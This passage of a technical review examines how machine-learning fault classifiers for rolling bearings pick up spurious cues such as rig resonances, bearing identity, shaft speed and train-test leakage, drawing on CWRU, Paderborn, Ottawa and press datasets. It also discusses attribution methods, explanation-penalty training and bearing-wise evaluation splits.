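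No network could reach these scores from impact rates alone. The classes cover three defect locations and the healthy state, and defects of different sizes in the same location produce impacts at the same rate. A classifier that identified the rate perfectly but picked the size at random would be right about a third of the time if all classes were equally common. It needs other information to distinguish a 7-mil pit from a 21-mil pit, such as the strength of the impacts, the shape of the resonances or the identity of the bearing. Bearing identity always works at CWRU because each defect has its own bearing.

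### Two alterations with opposite effects

The Grad-CAM maps of both networks mainly highlighted horizontal bands at the resonance frequencies. Liefstingh and colleagues suspected that the networks were classifying each half-second segment by its average level at each frequency. The maps alone are weak evidence for this because they are too coarse to show much else. Each cell of the smaller network's map covers 13.5 ms, but the impacts of an outer-race defect are about 9.3 ms apart, so a network that followed individual impacts could have produced the same bands.

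So they altered the spectrograms in two ways and gave them to the trained networks.

| Alteration | What it removes | What it keeps | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace each row with its mean over time | All change over time | Average level at each frequency | Negligible |
| Scale each row to the same energy | Differences in level between frequencies | Change over time within each row | Severe drop in most classes |

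The time averaging result is more informative than the row scaling result. Images with no change over time are unlike the training data, yet the networks still diagnosed the faults, so these networks did not need the time structure. The drop after row scaling may have occurred because the networks lost the cue they relied on, or because the scaled images were so unlike the training data that the output became meaningless.

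One class shows that the second explanation is at least partly true. After row scaling, the network still labeled some recordings of the 21-mil outer-race defect correctly, but it also gave this label, with high confidence, to an image of random noise. It apparently used the class as a default for noise-like images, and the correct answers after scaling were probably accidental. In other informal trials, the network sometimes identified a fault correctly from the Grad-CAM map alone, which fits the idea that the position of the bands is enough.

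The alterations show that the networks depended on something that remains after averaging over time. Liefstingh and colleagues go further and attribute the frequency profile mainly to the test rig's transfer function. But damage also changes the profile, because stronger impacts raise the level around each resonance and a defect can alter the transfer function itself. Row scaling removes all these effects together, so it cannot show which of them the networks used.

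The Grad-CAM maps group by sensor location, which is better evidence that the rig influenced what the networks learned. Within each comparison, the defect was the same and only the path to the sensor differed, so the networks seem to have learned several resonance patterns for one fault. But if Grad-CAM tends to mark the bright regions of a spectrogram, its maps will group this way because the spectrograms do, regardless of what the network uses. Liefstingh and colleagues also cite a benchmark study by Smith and Randall, who found that the assembly of the CWRU rig affected the vibration more than the defects did.

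### The repeat on SKF's own bearings

They repeated the tests on SKF recordings of another bearing type to see whether the result was specific to CWRU. The SKF defects were rectangular engravings on the outer ring, in six sizes from 0.1 to 8 mm, and a bearing without a defect formed the seventh class. The shaft always turned at 1,500 revolutions per minute, while the load and defect position varied. The Grad-CAM maps again followed the resonances, and the two alterations had the same opposing effects as on CWRU.

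All six defects are on the outer ring and produce impacts at the same rate, so the impact rate can separate healthy from damaged bearings here but not one defect size from another. Learning that rate would help little in a network trained mostly to tell sizes apart, so the repeat is weaker evidence than it seems that networks generally rely more on resonances.

The exception is the healthy class, where rhythm would have been useful. Both networks scored an F1 of zero on this class, meaning that they identified no healthy recording. F1 combines the share of a class that a network finds with the share of its reports of that class that are correct.

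The larger network had a perfect F1 score for the four largest defects, so it cannot have assigned a healthy recording to any of them. It must have classified every healthy recording as a defect of 0.1 or 0.25 mm. A network that relies on the level of the resonances could easily make this mistake, because a tiny defect barely raises that level. Having too few healthy training examples could also cause the mistake.

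The networks' overall F1 scores were still 0.84 and 0.88. A plant using either network would get a false alarm for every healthy bearing like the one in the test.

### How much rhythm the spectrogram contained

Before blaming the networks for ignoring the rhythm, one should ask how much of it reached them. The spectrogram window moves 128 samples at a time. At 12,000 samples per second, this gives

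$$\frac{12{,}000}{128}=93.75\ \text{frames per second}$$

Frames at this rate can represent fluctuations only up to half the frame rate, about 47 Hz. Faster fluctuations appear at a false, lower frequency, an effect called aliasing. Resizing the image to 112 columns doesn't help, because it only interpolates between the roughly 45 original frames.

The window also weakens fast fluctuations, because it averages the energy over $T=256/12{,}000$ seconds, or 21.3 ms. Liefstingh and colleagues used a Hann window, which tapers smoothly to zero at both ends. For the total energy in a resonance band, the fraction of a fluctuation at frequency $f$ that remains is the magnitude of

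$$g(f)=\frac{\sin(\pi fT)}{\pi fT}\cdot\frac{4}{(1-f^2T^2)(4-f^2T^2)}$$

The table applies this to the impact rates of the CWRU bearing at its highest and lowest listed speeds.

| Defect | Fluctuation that remains | Apparent rate at 1,797 rpm | Apparent rate at 1,730 rpm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer race | 8–10% | 13.6 Hz | 9.6 Hz |
| Inner race | About 0.4% | 25.3 Hz | 31.4 Hz |
| Ball | Under 0.5% | 46.3 Hz | 42.2 Hz |

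Almost nothing remains of the inner-race and ball rhythms. Aliasing also destroys their simple relation to shaft speed. When the shaft slows by 3.7%, the apparent outer-race rate falls by 29% while the apparent inner-race rate rises by 24%, so a network would have to learn a different pattern for each load. The input format may therefore have caused part of the result, and the finding that these networks ignored time structure may not apply to networks that receive the waveform.

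The networks could also have detected the rhythm of the impacts along the frequency axis. Perfectly regular inner-race impacts produce spectral lines about 162 Hz apart. The spectrogram's rows are 47 Hz apart before resizing, close enough to show these lines as separate horizontal stripes. Averaging over time would preserve the stripes and row scaling would erase them, so a network that used the stripe spacing would react to both alterations as the SKF networks did. Grad-CAM's 160 Hz cells are too coarse to show the stripes. Small variations in the interval between impacts blur the stripes near the resonances, where the energy is highest, so the networks are less likely to have used the stripes than the resonance levels, but the alterations do not rule it out.

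Retraining could show whether the network ignores changes over time because of what it learned or because of the limits of its input. Images made with a 64-sample window that moves 32 samples at a time would have 375 frames per second, enough for all three impact rates. They would keep about 88% of the fluctuation at BPFO and 74% at BPFI, but their rows would be 187.5 Hz apart. If a network trained on these images still ignored changes over time, the format could not be the reason. Training a new network on row-scaled images would also remove the objection that the altered input differs from what the network was trained on.

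A spectrogram image also discards phase, the position of each wave within its cycle. Nagahama, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Investigation of the Impact of Phase Information on Fault Diagnosis*, tested whether phase helps to recognise an unbalanced rotor. They attached washers to a shaft in five arrangements, added a balanced class and recorded vibration in three directions. Segments usually begin at an arbitrary point in the shaft's turn, but they shifted each segment so that the once-per-turn vibration in one direction began at phase zero, and shifted the other directions by the same time.

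This raised the accuracy of a transformer from 90.8% to 96.2%, while aligning each direction separately gave 93.5%. Separate alignment erases the phase differences between directions, so the lower accuracy suggests that these differences helped the transformer tell the classes apart. But two of the six network types did no better with the differences than without them.

The study covers only imbalance and uses no attributions. The team trained new networks for each version of the data, so the results show what information is available in phase, but not what an existing classifier uses. The finding still matters for reading attributions because frequency-domain SHAP leaves phase in the residual. If a classifier relied on phase, a plot of the power scores would not show it.

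### The healthy class and a line at 360 Hz

Chen and colleagues gave their network the waveform, which contains the full rhythm of the impacts. Their cyclic-spectral maps score pairs of carrier and modulation frequency, and they interpret the CWRU fault classes through pairs such as BPFI on a 2.74 kHz carrier. This led them to a more favourable reading of those classes than the SKF team's. The two studies don't contradict each other, since they differ in input format, classes and attribution method. The impact rate in each pair agrees with bearing theory, but the carrier is a property of the rig, and a score for the pair doesn't show how much each contributes.

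The same applies to their gearbox, where the gears' modulation rates do not distinguish wear from a cracked tooth, so the network must use another cue to tell them apart. The resonances between 2.1 and 2.3 kHz are obvious candidates, but they may not carry over to another gearbox.

The healthy CWRU class is the most doubtful case. Its attribution rests on the 360 Hz line, which the paper ties to 12 rolling elements, although the bearing has nine. The explanation would be odd even for a bearing with 12 balls, because $N$ balls pass a fixed point at $N$ times the *cage* frequency, which for this geometry is about 40% of the shaft frequency.

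The line could come from something else on the shaft that vibrates 12 times per turn, or it could be a mains harmonic. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning Algorithms for Bearing Fault Diagnostics* (2019) notes that the rig has an induction motor. Such a motor turns slightly slower than its rotating magnetic field and slows further as the load increases, so recordings at different loads can tell the two sources apart. At 3 horsepower, a line locked to the shaft would have dropped to 346 Hz.

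The segments that Chen and colleagues used are too short to distinguish the mains line from 12 times the shaft frequency. They come from recordings at 1 horsepower, where 12 times the shaft frequency is 354.4 Hz. This is 5.6 Hz below the mains line, but the points in a segment's spectrum are 6 Hz apart. A full recording lasts about ten seconds and has points 0.1 Hz apart, so it would separate the two frequencies even at this one load.

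The sampling rate needs checking before the comparison, because papers report different rates for the healthy recordings. Rosa and colleagues and *Explainable fault and severity classification for rolling element bearings using Kolmogorov-Arnold networks* (2024) both give 48,000 samples per second. *Simultaneous Energy Harvesting and Bearing Fault Detection using Piezoelectric Cantilevers* (2025) gives 12,000 and mentions a healthy signal of 40 seconds. Ten seconds at the higher rate contain the same number of samples as 40 seconds at the lower one, so the 2025 paper may have used the wrong rate for the file.

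That mistake divides every frequency in the healthy recordings by four, so a line that appears at 360 Hz would really be at 1,440 Hz. It would also create a spurious cue, because only the healthy class would have a compressed spectrum, and a network could use that difference to score perfectly without learning anything about bearings. The once-per-turn line, if visible, offers a quick check. At 1 horsepower it should be at 29.5 Hz, but a program that reads the file at the wrong rate would put it at 7.4 Hz.

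The GitHub user srigas reports in *CWRU Bearing Dataset in .npz format* that the healthy file for 1,750 revolutions per minute also contains the recording for 1,772. A program that loads the wrong series would compare a recording with itself. The line would then appear at the same frequency both times, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that its frequency does not change with shaft speed. The recordings at 1,797 and 1,730 revolutions per minute avoid this problem and give the largest difference in speed.

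The cause of the line is still uncertain. Neither candidate would be a sound reason to call a bearing healthy, because the mains supply and the rest of the shaft can still produce the line when a bearing is damaged. With a 50 Hz supply, the corresponding mains line would be at 300 Hz. To test how much the network depends on the line, an engineer could filter it out of healthy recordings and add it to faulty ones. If the diagnoses changed, the network would be unsafe to use elsewhere, whatever the line's source.

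### A press model that learned production speed

In the CWRU case, the suspicion came from arithmetic on the bearing frequencies, not from the attribution. In the sheet-metal case that *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* cites, it came from knowledge of the process. For *Right on Time*, Kraus, Steinmann and colleagues (2024) recorded a high-speed press that punches and draws small metal parts. A sensor above the punch measured force 25,000 times per second, and the team resampled each stroke to 4,096 points. The network had to classify each stroke's force curve as coming from a normal or a defective run.

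The press ran at six speeds from 80 to 225 strokes per minute. Each speed had a normal run and a run with altered spring stiffness in the blank holder, which clamps the sheet. The altered springs made the parts tear. Speed does not affect part quality, but it changes friction and the impact of the clamping plate, both of which affect the force curve.

Kraus and colleagues deliberately linked speed to the label. They trained on the normal runs at the three lowest speeds and the defective runs at the three highest, then tested on fast normal runs and slow defective ones. The dataset's page, *Production Press Sensor Data (P2S)*, calls speed a "decoy".

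A network that used only speed would get every test stroke wrong. The actual network averaged 66% accuracy over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, so it must also have used some evidence of the defect. It received only the force curve, so speed could influence it only through the curve's shape. The survey is therefore inaccurate when it describes the model as having used speed instead of force.

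An expert had identified four regions of the curve that change with speed: where the clamping plate touches down, where deep drawing starts, where it ends and where the plate lifts off. Integrated gradients showed that the network concentrated on the middle two. Because the team had built the cue into the training set and knew from the physics where to look, the attribution showed which of the known regions the network was using but did not discover the cue itself.

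### Constraining explanations during training

Kraus and colleagues then used the attributions to correct the network. A person marks the suspect regions with a mask $a$ that is 1 inside them and 0 elsewhere. During training, the network pays a penalty for any attribution $e$ inside the mask, in addition to the usual penalty for wrong labels:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{label}}+\lambda\,\frac1D\sum_x\sum_i\big(a_i(x)\,e_i(x)\big)^2$$

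Here $D$ is the number of training examples, and $\lambda$ sets how much the explanation counts relative to the label. The method recomputes the attributions as the network changes, so training pushes the network to find other evidence. After the team masked the two middle regions, new attributions showed that the network still relied on unsuitable parts of the curve, so they extended the mask to all four regions.

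| Training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Speed linked to the label | 66% |
| Same data, two regions masked | 78% |
| Same data, four regions masked | 82% |
| Normal and defective runs at the same speeds | 95% |

The full mask closed a little over half of the gap to the network trained on balanced speeds, though the comparison is approximate because the last row uses a different division of the runs. Balanced data still helped much more than the correction did, so varying the speed within each class is the better remedy for anyone who can still choose what to record.

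The penalty rewards low attribution inside the mask, so low attribution there is not independent proof that the network has stopped using speed. The network might be using another trace of speed outside the mask, or using the masked region in a way that integrated gradients barely registers. The accuracy figures are therefore essential, because only test strokes with a different link between speed and label can show that the correction worked.

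Some cues, such as hum, do not occur at a particular time. For these, Kraus and colleagues take a Fourier transform of the time-domain scores and penalise chosen frequencies. In the earlier example of a linear model, this transform put the peak at twice the frequency that the model used. Their version avoids that error because it multiplies the average gradient by the absolute value of each sample. The product $\cos\theta\,|\cos\theta|$ repeats at the same rate as $\cos\theta$, so the peak falls at the frequency that the model used.

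With this change, the scores no longer add up to the difference between two outputs, and a linear model that is sensitive to 60 Hz can show a peak there even for a recording without hum. That is acceptable in a penalty meant to remove the sensitivity, but it would be misleading when diagnosing what the network used for one particular recording.

They tested both versions on Fault Detection A, a machine-fault dataset. In the frequency test, they added a faint sine wave to every training signal, with a different frequency for each class, and left it out of the test signals. This closely resembles mains interference that happens to accompany a label. In the time test, they replaced part of each training signal with a sine wave. The table gives test accuracy for a convolutional network and for a larger network built on a pretrained language model.

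| Planted cue | Network | No cue | Cue, no penalty | Cue and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine over the whole signal | Convolutional | 99% | 87% | 90% |
| Sine over the whole signal | Language-model based | 98% | 72% | 98% |
| Sine in part of the signal | Convolutional | 99% | 74% | 93% |
| Sine in part of the signal | Language-model based | 98% | 53% | 98% |

The benefit depends strongly on the network. When the cue was in part of the signal, stopping training early brought the convolutional network to 91% accuracy, almost as high as the penalty did, but the larger network reached only 67%. Both remedies relied on validation data without the cue, either to decide when to stop training or to choose $\lambda$. An engineer who has not noticed that hum accompanies the faulty recordings is unlikely to have such data.

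Masking need not take much work. With masks on only 5% of the training signals, the convolutional network improved from 74% to 88% when the cue was in only part of the signal. But the team generated these masks from cues it had planted, so the experiment measures how well a known cue can be corrected, not whether a person would have found it.

The method should suit a fault classifier that has learned mains hum, since hum occupies a few narrow lines that a mask can cover. Resonances are harder to mask because the rig-specific cue and the ringing from the impacts share the same frequencies. In the CWRU recordings, a mask from 2.6 to 3.0 kHz would suppress much of the fault signal along with the cue. The press data may have the same problem on a smaller scale. The four masked regions cover about 27% of the curve, including the start and end of deep drawing, where a tearing part could also alter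 the curve.

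## Tests on bearings, loads and speeds the model has not seen

Without test strokes in which speed no longer matched the label, Kraus and colleagues could not have told that their correction worked. The same kind of test can expose a spurious cue in a fault classifier without any attribution method. If a classifier does well on its training bearings and badly on others, it has relied on something that the others lack. Whether a test can show this depends on how researchers split their recordings into training and test data.

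### Three ways to divide 30 recordings

Vieira and colleagues illustrate the choice with an imaginary dataset of 15 bearings, of which five are healthy, five have inner-race damage and five have outer-race damage. Each bearing runs once at 1,800 revolutions per minute and once at 1,200 under a different load, which gives 30 recordings.

| Split | Training data | Test data | Bearings in both |
|---|---|---|---|
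| Segment-wise | Some segments of every recording | The other segments of the same recordings | All 15 |
| Condition-wise | Every bearing at 1,800 rpm | Every bearing at 1,200 rpm | All 15 |
| Bearing-wise | Three bearings of each kind, both speeds | The other two of each kind, both speeds | None |

A high score is evidence that a model has not just memorised its training bearings only under the bearing-wise split. A model that cannot detect damage could still recognise each training bearing and remember its label. Under the segment-wise split it would be right almost every time, because segments of one recording are nearly alike. It would also be right under the condition-wise split whenever the signal features that identify a bearing persist after speed and load change. Under the bearing-wise split it could only guess, and would be right about a third of the time.

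The McMaster University thesis *Challenges in the Practical Application of Data-Driven Fault Detection and Diagnosis* reports that individual ball bearings have their own vibration signatures.

To show how far memorising can raise a score, Vieira and colleagues simulated 48 bearings. Three features carried information about damage, and each bearing had one further feature of its own. Damage raised each of the three features by 1.5, against random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best possible damage detector averages the three and compares the result with 0.75, which gives an accuracy of

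$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.5\sqrt3}{2}\right)\approx 90.3\%$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the test samples came from training bearings, a logistic regression and a decision tree both exceeded this ceiling, which they could do only by recognising bearings. The team had made the identity features more than five times as strong as the damage features, so the simulation cannot tell us how common memorising is in practice. It does show that leakage can reverse a comparison. Logistic regression looked better on familiar bearings, while the decision tree was better on new ones once training included at least four bearings.

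Of the 18 papers from 2025 that the team reviewed, eight split their data at random, nine split by condition and one did not explain its split. None used separate bearings for training and testing, so models that memorised individual bearings could have inflated any of the near-perfect scores. *Test-Training Leakage in Evaluation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Condition-Based Maintenance* (2024) also calls the problem fairly widespread.

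### One network, several test sets

Several teams had already compared ways of splitting data into training and test sets. Vieira and colleagues summarise four such studies, in which accuracy fell from near 100% to around 40–60% when the test bearings were not in the training data. Rosa and colleagues describe two studies that used the CWRU data. In one, Hendriks and colleagues found that the accuracy of deep networks fell from 95% to 53% when they split the data by defect size instead of load. In the other, Abburi and colleagues used simpler models, and the accuracy of one of them fell from 85.8% to 69.5%.

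In *Impact of Data Leakage in Vibration Signals Used for Bearing Fault Diagnosis*, Wheat, Mohrenschildt and colleagues (2024) compared three ways of splitting recordings from McMaster University and Paderborn. They paired each of three linear methods with ordinary spectra and with envelope analysis, and accuracy dropped by more than 40% depending on the split. None of these six classifiers was a deep network, so leakage affects simple models too. Of 55 earlier papers that used the Paderborn data, they judged ten likely to be affected and found only six that dealt with leakage properly.

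These comparisons have a weakness, because moving to a bearing-wise split usually removes bearings from the training set, and less varied training data can also lower a score. An experiment by Rosa and colleagues suggests that this effect is large. They measured performance by macro AUROC, which is the AUROC averaged over fault types. For one fault type, AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a recording with the fault higher than a recording without it, so guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking 100%. Their network scored 91.1% when it trained on two thirds of the faulty bearings and 79.8% when it trained on one third. The variety of bearings mattered far more than the amount of data, since the network still scored 90.4% when it trained on two thirds of the bearings but only half of each recording.

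Vieira and colleagues therefore trained each network once and changed only the test recordings. Each was a convolutional network with wide filters in its first layer, and took the waveform, the spectrum or the envelope spectrum as input. Besides CWRU and Paderborn, they used a University of Ottawa dataset of 20 bearings, each recorded healthy, with weak damage and with strong damage. The table gives the macro AUROC in per cent for the waveform, spectrum and envelope spectrum, in that order.

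| Test recordings | Ottawa | Paderborn | CWRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| New bearings | 86 / 89 / 86 | 54 / 60 / 74 | 63 / 64 / 64 |
| Training bearings in a new condition | 90 / 94 / 94 | 85 / 90 / 85 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Training bearings, repeat measurement | n/a | 100 / 100 / 100 | n/a |
| Unused parts of the training recordings | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |

Fewer training bearings cannot explain these gaps, because both results come from the same network within each dataset and input type. With Paderborn waveforms, the network ranks faults barely better than chance on new bearings but almost perfectly on repeat measurements of the training bearings.

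The CWRU networks had an especially hard task because each trained on just three recordings, one per fault type. The training data therefore gave no way to distinguish the effects of a fault from those of the individual bearing. Testing at other loads would still have suggested a perfect classifier.

The Ottawa dataset shows the smallest gain from testing on familiar bearings in a new condition, which for Ottawa means a new damage severity. One reason is that the team exchanged only the strong-damage recordings, so most of the test set still came from new bearings. Another is that the same Ottawa bearing appears as both healthy and damaged, so recognising the bearing is not enough to determine the label. Recording each bearing before and after damage is a good defence against classifiers using bearing identity as a cue.

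The team also examined the internal features of one CWRU network that used waveforms. They took the 15 features with the largest weights for each fault type and compared their values across recordings. The values were similar at every load for the training bearings, but inconsistent for other bearings with inner-race or outer-race defects of a different size. The features for ball faults were more consistent across bearings but also responded to other faults. This is fairly direct evidence that the network relied on bearing-specific features. On new bearings, it still scored 94.8% for inner-race faults, compared with 78.7% for ball faults and 53.9% for outer-race faults.

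### What carries over to new bearings

Those networks used fixed, untuned settings. In a separate comparison, Vieira and colleagues tuned their models and averaged the results over 100 bearing-wise splits. One of the models was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Its inputs were general statistics of the waveform, along with the envelope amplitudes at the fault frequencies and their multiples.

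| Model and input | Ottawa | Paderborn | CWRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, waveform | 91% | 55% | 63% |
| Network, spectrum | 93% | 64% | 71% |
| Network, envelope spectrum | 90% | 80% | 75% |
| Random forest, calculated features | 86% | 70% | 84% |

The network did best with the envelope spectrum as input on Paderborn and CWRU. This is consistent with impact rates carrying over to new bearings better than resonances do, because the envelope spectrum shows those rates directly. But the envelope spectrum had no advantage on Ottawa, and the random forest, which was given the fault frequencies directly, did best only on CWRU. The Paderborn results also varied widely, with standard deviations of 13 to 20 percentage points between splits.

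Even the best Paderborn network would be hard to use. With its threshold set to catch 90% of outer-race faults, it would raise a false alarm on 60% of recordings without such a fault. For inner-race faults, the false alarm rate would be 24%.

Training on more bearings raised the average score on all three datasets. On Ottawa, the team kept the number of training samples constant while it varied the number of bearings, and the improvement remained.

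Lessmeier and colleagues reported a contrary result in the original Paderborn paper, with 98.3% accuracy, apparently on a strict bearing-wise split. Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce it, and the disagreement is unresolved. The choice of features or test bearings might explain the difference, since scores vary greatly from split to split.

### Two healthy bearings

CWRU has only one healthy pair of bearings, so a classifier with a "healthy" class must be trained and tested on the same pair. Hendriks and colleagues used different damaged bearings for training and testing but had to divide the healthy recordings by load. A network could then recognise the healthy pair and appear never to raise a false alarm.

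Rosa and colleagues avoid a healthy class by using separate yes-or-no detectors for inner-race, outer-race and ball faults at each end of the motor. A bearing counts as healthy when no detector finds a fault. The inner-race detector can use outer-race and ball faults as its negative examples, so all recordings of the healthy pair can go into the test set. This multi-label setup also allows for two faults in one bearing. At thresholds that caught 90% of the faults, the false-alarm rate was 9% for ball faults, 15% for inner-race faults and 16.5% for outer-race faults.

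They state that this removes the leakage completely, but some remains. When the damaged bearing is at one end of the motor, the bearing at the other end is healthy, and its signal serves as a "no" example in training. According to Vieira and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the earlier study, the dataset has only two healthy bearings, which supply these examples throughout. The detectors have therefore already been trained on the healthy test bearings, with the correct labels.

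The later study closes this gap by training on healthy signals from one end of the motor and testing on those from the other. It also discards the recordings with two healthy bearings. A false alarm may then be due to the change of location rather than the bearing. Another option, which Vieira and colleagues attribute to Matania and colleagues, is to leave out healthy recordings and classify only known faults. This avoids the leak but doesn't test whether a model can tell a faulty bearing from a healthy one. Under any of these schemes, any false-alarm rate measured on the CWRU data comes from at most two healthy bearings.

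### A new bearing also means a new assembly

At CWRU, changing the bearing meant taking the rig apart. Smith and Randall (2015) applied three established diagnostic techniques to the recordings and found that assembly seemed to matter more than defect size. As Rosa and colleagues recount, relatively few recordings showed the classic signs of their fault, and many showed signs of mechanical looseness. The scores from Rosa and colleagues' own network did not rise with defect size, which is consistent with the earlier finding on that point. They suggest that predicting defect size from this dataset may be impossible. The SKF networks that appeared to predict it may have recognised the assembly or the bearing instead.

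Assembly effects also make a bearing-wise test harder to interpret. In the fixed-network experiment, the new CWRU bearings differed from the training bearings in defect size and assembly as well as identity, and any of the three could have caused the fall from 100% to about 63%. Removing and refitting one damaged bearing several times would help separate these causes. If a network trained on the first assembly still recognised the fault after the refits but failed on another bearing with the same defect, assembly could not be the main cause.

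### Load and speed

*Leakage-Safe, Reproducible Benchmarking for Vibration-Based Fault Diagnosis* (Knap, Jachymczyk and Lalik, 2026) compares six kinds of change between training and test data. It reports macro-F1, the average of the per-class F1 scores. The table gives the best classical model and the best deep network for each change.

| What changes | Dataset | Damaged bearings shared? | Classical | Deep |
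|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load | CWRU | Yes | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Sampling rate, 12 to 48 kHz | CWRU | Yes | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Defect size | CWRU | No | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Speed, 1,500 to 900 rpm | Paderborn | Yes | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Artificial to natural damage | Paderborn | No | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Bearing | Paderborn | No | 0.36 | 0.33 |

Despite its title, the benchmark always separates training and test data by recording, but not always by bearing. The perfect score for a change of load is therefore open to the same doubt as the condition-wise results above. The low score for new Paderborn bearings comes from only four test bearings, one per class. Random guessing would score about 0.25.

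The speed result shows that a condition-wise split is not always easy. Every bearing appeared in training, yet the best network reached only 0.54 when the shaft slowed by 40%. What it had learned about the bearings or their damage mostly did not transfer to the lower speed. In the CWRU load test, by contrast, the shaft speed changed by less than 4%.

Han, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Operating Conditions for Learning-based Multi-condition Fault Diagnosis*, compared the effects of changing speed and load on a gearbox, lowering each by a quarter. They trained a network on steady running at both settings and tested it on recordings of the change between them. When the load varied, the network diagnosed every fault correctly. When the speed varied, its average accuracy for a broken tooth was 80%. Training a new classifier on the network's internal features raised this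 to 95%, which means that much of the loss came from the final decision step rather than from missing information. In a two-dimensional plot of the raw vibration, the recordings separated by speed but not by load.

Load can still dominate a network's internal features. In *Unsupervised Feature Space Analysis for Robust Motor Fault Diagnosis*, El Joulani, Kalganova and Pamela (2026) trained a network on motor-current data from KAIST, a Korean university, recorded at loads of 0, 2 and 4 Nm. They then repeatedly split the examples into groups with similar internal features, without using the labels. The first split separated the 4 Nm examples from those at the two lower loads, and only later splits separated the fault types. In the Paderborn data, whose two loads differ by only 0.6 Nm, the loads separated much later and some groups stayed mixed.

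They also tried to remove the influence of load by deleting the direction in which the features varied most. The average score then fell from 74 to 37, on a scale where 100 means each group contains a single fault type. Information about load and faults was evidently mixed in the same features.

This finding concerns current signals, and vibration may behave differently. It also doesn't show that load is a spurious cue. Every KAIST fault type occurs at every load, so load alone barely predicts the label, and a feature can vary greatly without affecting the classifier's decision. The paper reports that accuracy falls from 100% at 0 Nm to 53% at 4 Nm, but these figures seem to come from networks that were each trained and tested at a single load. If so, they show that the task is harder at 4 Nm but don't measure transfer between loads.

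### From a lower score to a named cue

If a classifier does worse on new data, it relied on something that did not carry over, but that something can be the fault's own signature. In their sampling-rate test, Knap and colleagues did not resample the recordings, so the impacts of a CWRU outer-race defect come about 112 samples apart in training and 446 in the test. A network that had learned the correct impact interval in samples would fail, even though it had learned real physics. Such a failure comes from ordinary distribution shift, a change that takes the data outside what the model learned to handle.

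A classifier can also score high while relying on a rig-specific cue, because all bearings in each of these datasets ran on a single rig. Vieira and colleagues therefore recommend holding out whole machines when a classifier is meant for machines it has not seen.

To explain a drop in accuracy on new bearings, an attribution would have to identify the feature that did not carry over. The CWRU network's internal features were specific to its training bearings, but the analysis did not link them to anything in the vibration signal. Suppose an attribution traces a network's outer-race diagnoses to a band near 2.87 kHz in recordings of the training bearing, and the new bearings have little energy there. That would be consistent with the drop in accuracy but would not prove its cause. The usual check is to weaken the band in the familiar recordings, but an engineer could also strengthen it in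 recordings of the new bearings. If the attribution is right, this should correct some missed diagnoses and cause false alarms in healthy recordings. If it does neither, the band is probably not the cue.

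## Does agreement with fault frequencies predict reliable diagnosis?

Few plants have the labelled recordings needed to test a classifier on new bearings. Computing an alignment score requires only the trained network and the recordings already at hand. If the score could predict how well a network will do on new bearings, engineers could reject a poor classifier before it missed a fault. Decker and colleagues used the Paderborn data to test whether it can.

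### Three networks and an envelope detector

They trained three networks to tell healthy bearings from bearings with outer-race damage. The training data were 10,950 quarter-second signals, about 52% of them from damaged bearings. The signals came from six healthy bearings and six with artificial damage, all running at 1,500 revolutions per minute (rpm). The first network was convolutional. The second was fully connected, so each unit in its first layer has a separate weight for each of the 16,000 samples in a signal. The third was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads the signal in order and keeps a running memory of it.

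For comparison, they used the simple envelope detector described earlier. They reset its threshold for each dataset to maximise F1, an advantage the networks did not have.

The first test mixed healthy signals with 4,059 faulty ones from five bearings with natural damage, at the same speed. The second used 3,070 signals at 900 rpm, 45% of them from naturally damaged bearings. The table gives precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of faulty signals found) as percentages.

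| Detector | Training data | Natural damage, 1,500 rpm | Natural damage, 900 rpm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 99.2 / 99.9 | 98.8 / 95.6 | 99.4 / 58.1 |
| LSTM | 99.5 / 99.3 | 99.1 / 81.4 | 99.6 / 52.4 |
| Fully connected | 98.0 / 99.6 | 95.8 / 63.9 | 48.7 / 46.2 |
| Envelope detector | 94.9 / 81.5 | 70.1 / 75.1 | 65.7 / 84.4 |

The networks perform almost identically on the training data, but the fully connected one misses over a third of the natural faults. At 900 rpm it barely distinguishes faulty signals from healthy ones. Judging from its precision and recall, it reports a fault in 46% of the faulty signals and 40% of the healthy ones. The other two networks almost never raise a false alarm at that speed, but they miss nearly half the faults. The envelope detector's F1 at that speed is 74%, compared with 73% for the convolutional network.

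To compute the alignment scores, Decker and colleagues took 200 training signals and 200 signals at 900 rpm that each network had classified as faulty. They computed attributions over the envelope spectrum with integrated gradients, LIME, Shapley values and GradSHAP, which averages gradients along paths from randomly chosen reference inputs. Using four methods made the result less likely to depend on any one of them. They also divided the training faults into detectable faults, which the envelope detector finds, and undetectable faults, which it misses.

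On detectable faults, the convolutional network had the highest alignment, followed by the LSTM and then the fully connected network. Their recall on natural damage followed the same order. At 900 rpm, the convolutional network and the LSTM again scored significantly higher than the fully connected network. Decker and colleagues conclude that alignment helps predict how well a model generalises.

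### How much the matching order proves

The first match is a real prediction in one respect, because the scores came from artificial damage and the recall came from natural damage in other bearings. The second match is less useful in practice because it required recordings at the new speed, though not their labels.

Three networks can come in six orders, so a meaningless score would rank them correctly by chance one time in six. The error bars on the alignment scores cover variation between signals, but not between repeated training runs of the same network.

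The F1 score on the training data is much simpler and gives the same prediction. It is 99.5% for the convolutional network, 99.4% for the LSTM and 98.8% for the fully connected network. An engineer who picked the network with the best training score would have made the same choice without any attributions. The alignment scores separated the networks more clearly, so they may be more dependable, but this experiment cannot establish that.

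The architecture could also explain both results. A convolutional network slides its filters along the signal, so it learns the shape of an impact only once. The fully connected network has to learn it separately for every position where an impact might occur. This could lower both its alignment and its recall on new bearings, without one causing the other. A better experiment would train several dozen networks of one architecture and check whether those with higher alignment also have higher recall on new bearings.

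The test is also weakened because every healthy test signal came from a bearing that had supplied training signals. At 1,500 rpm, each of the six healthy Paderborn bearings has 20 four-second recordings in each of three settings, which gives 960 quarter-second signals per bearing. The training set contained roughly 5,260 healthy signals, and five bearings could supply only 4,800, so it included signals from all six.

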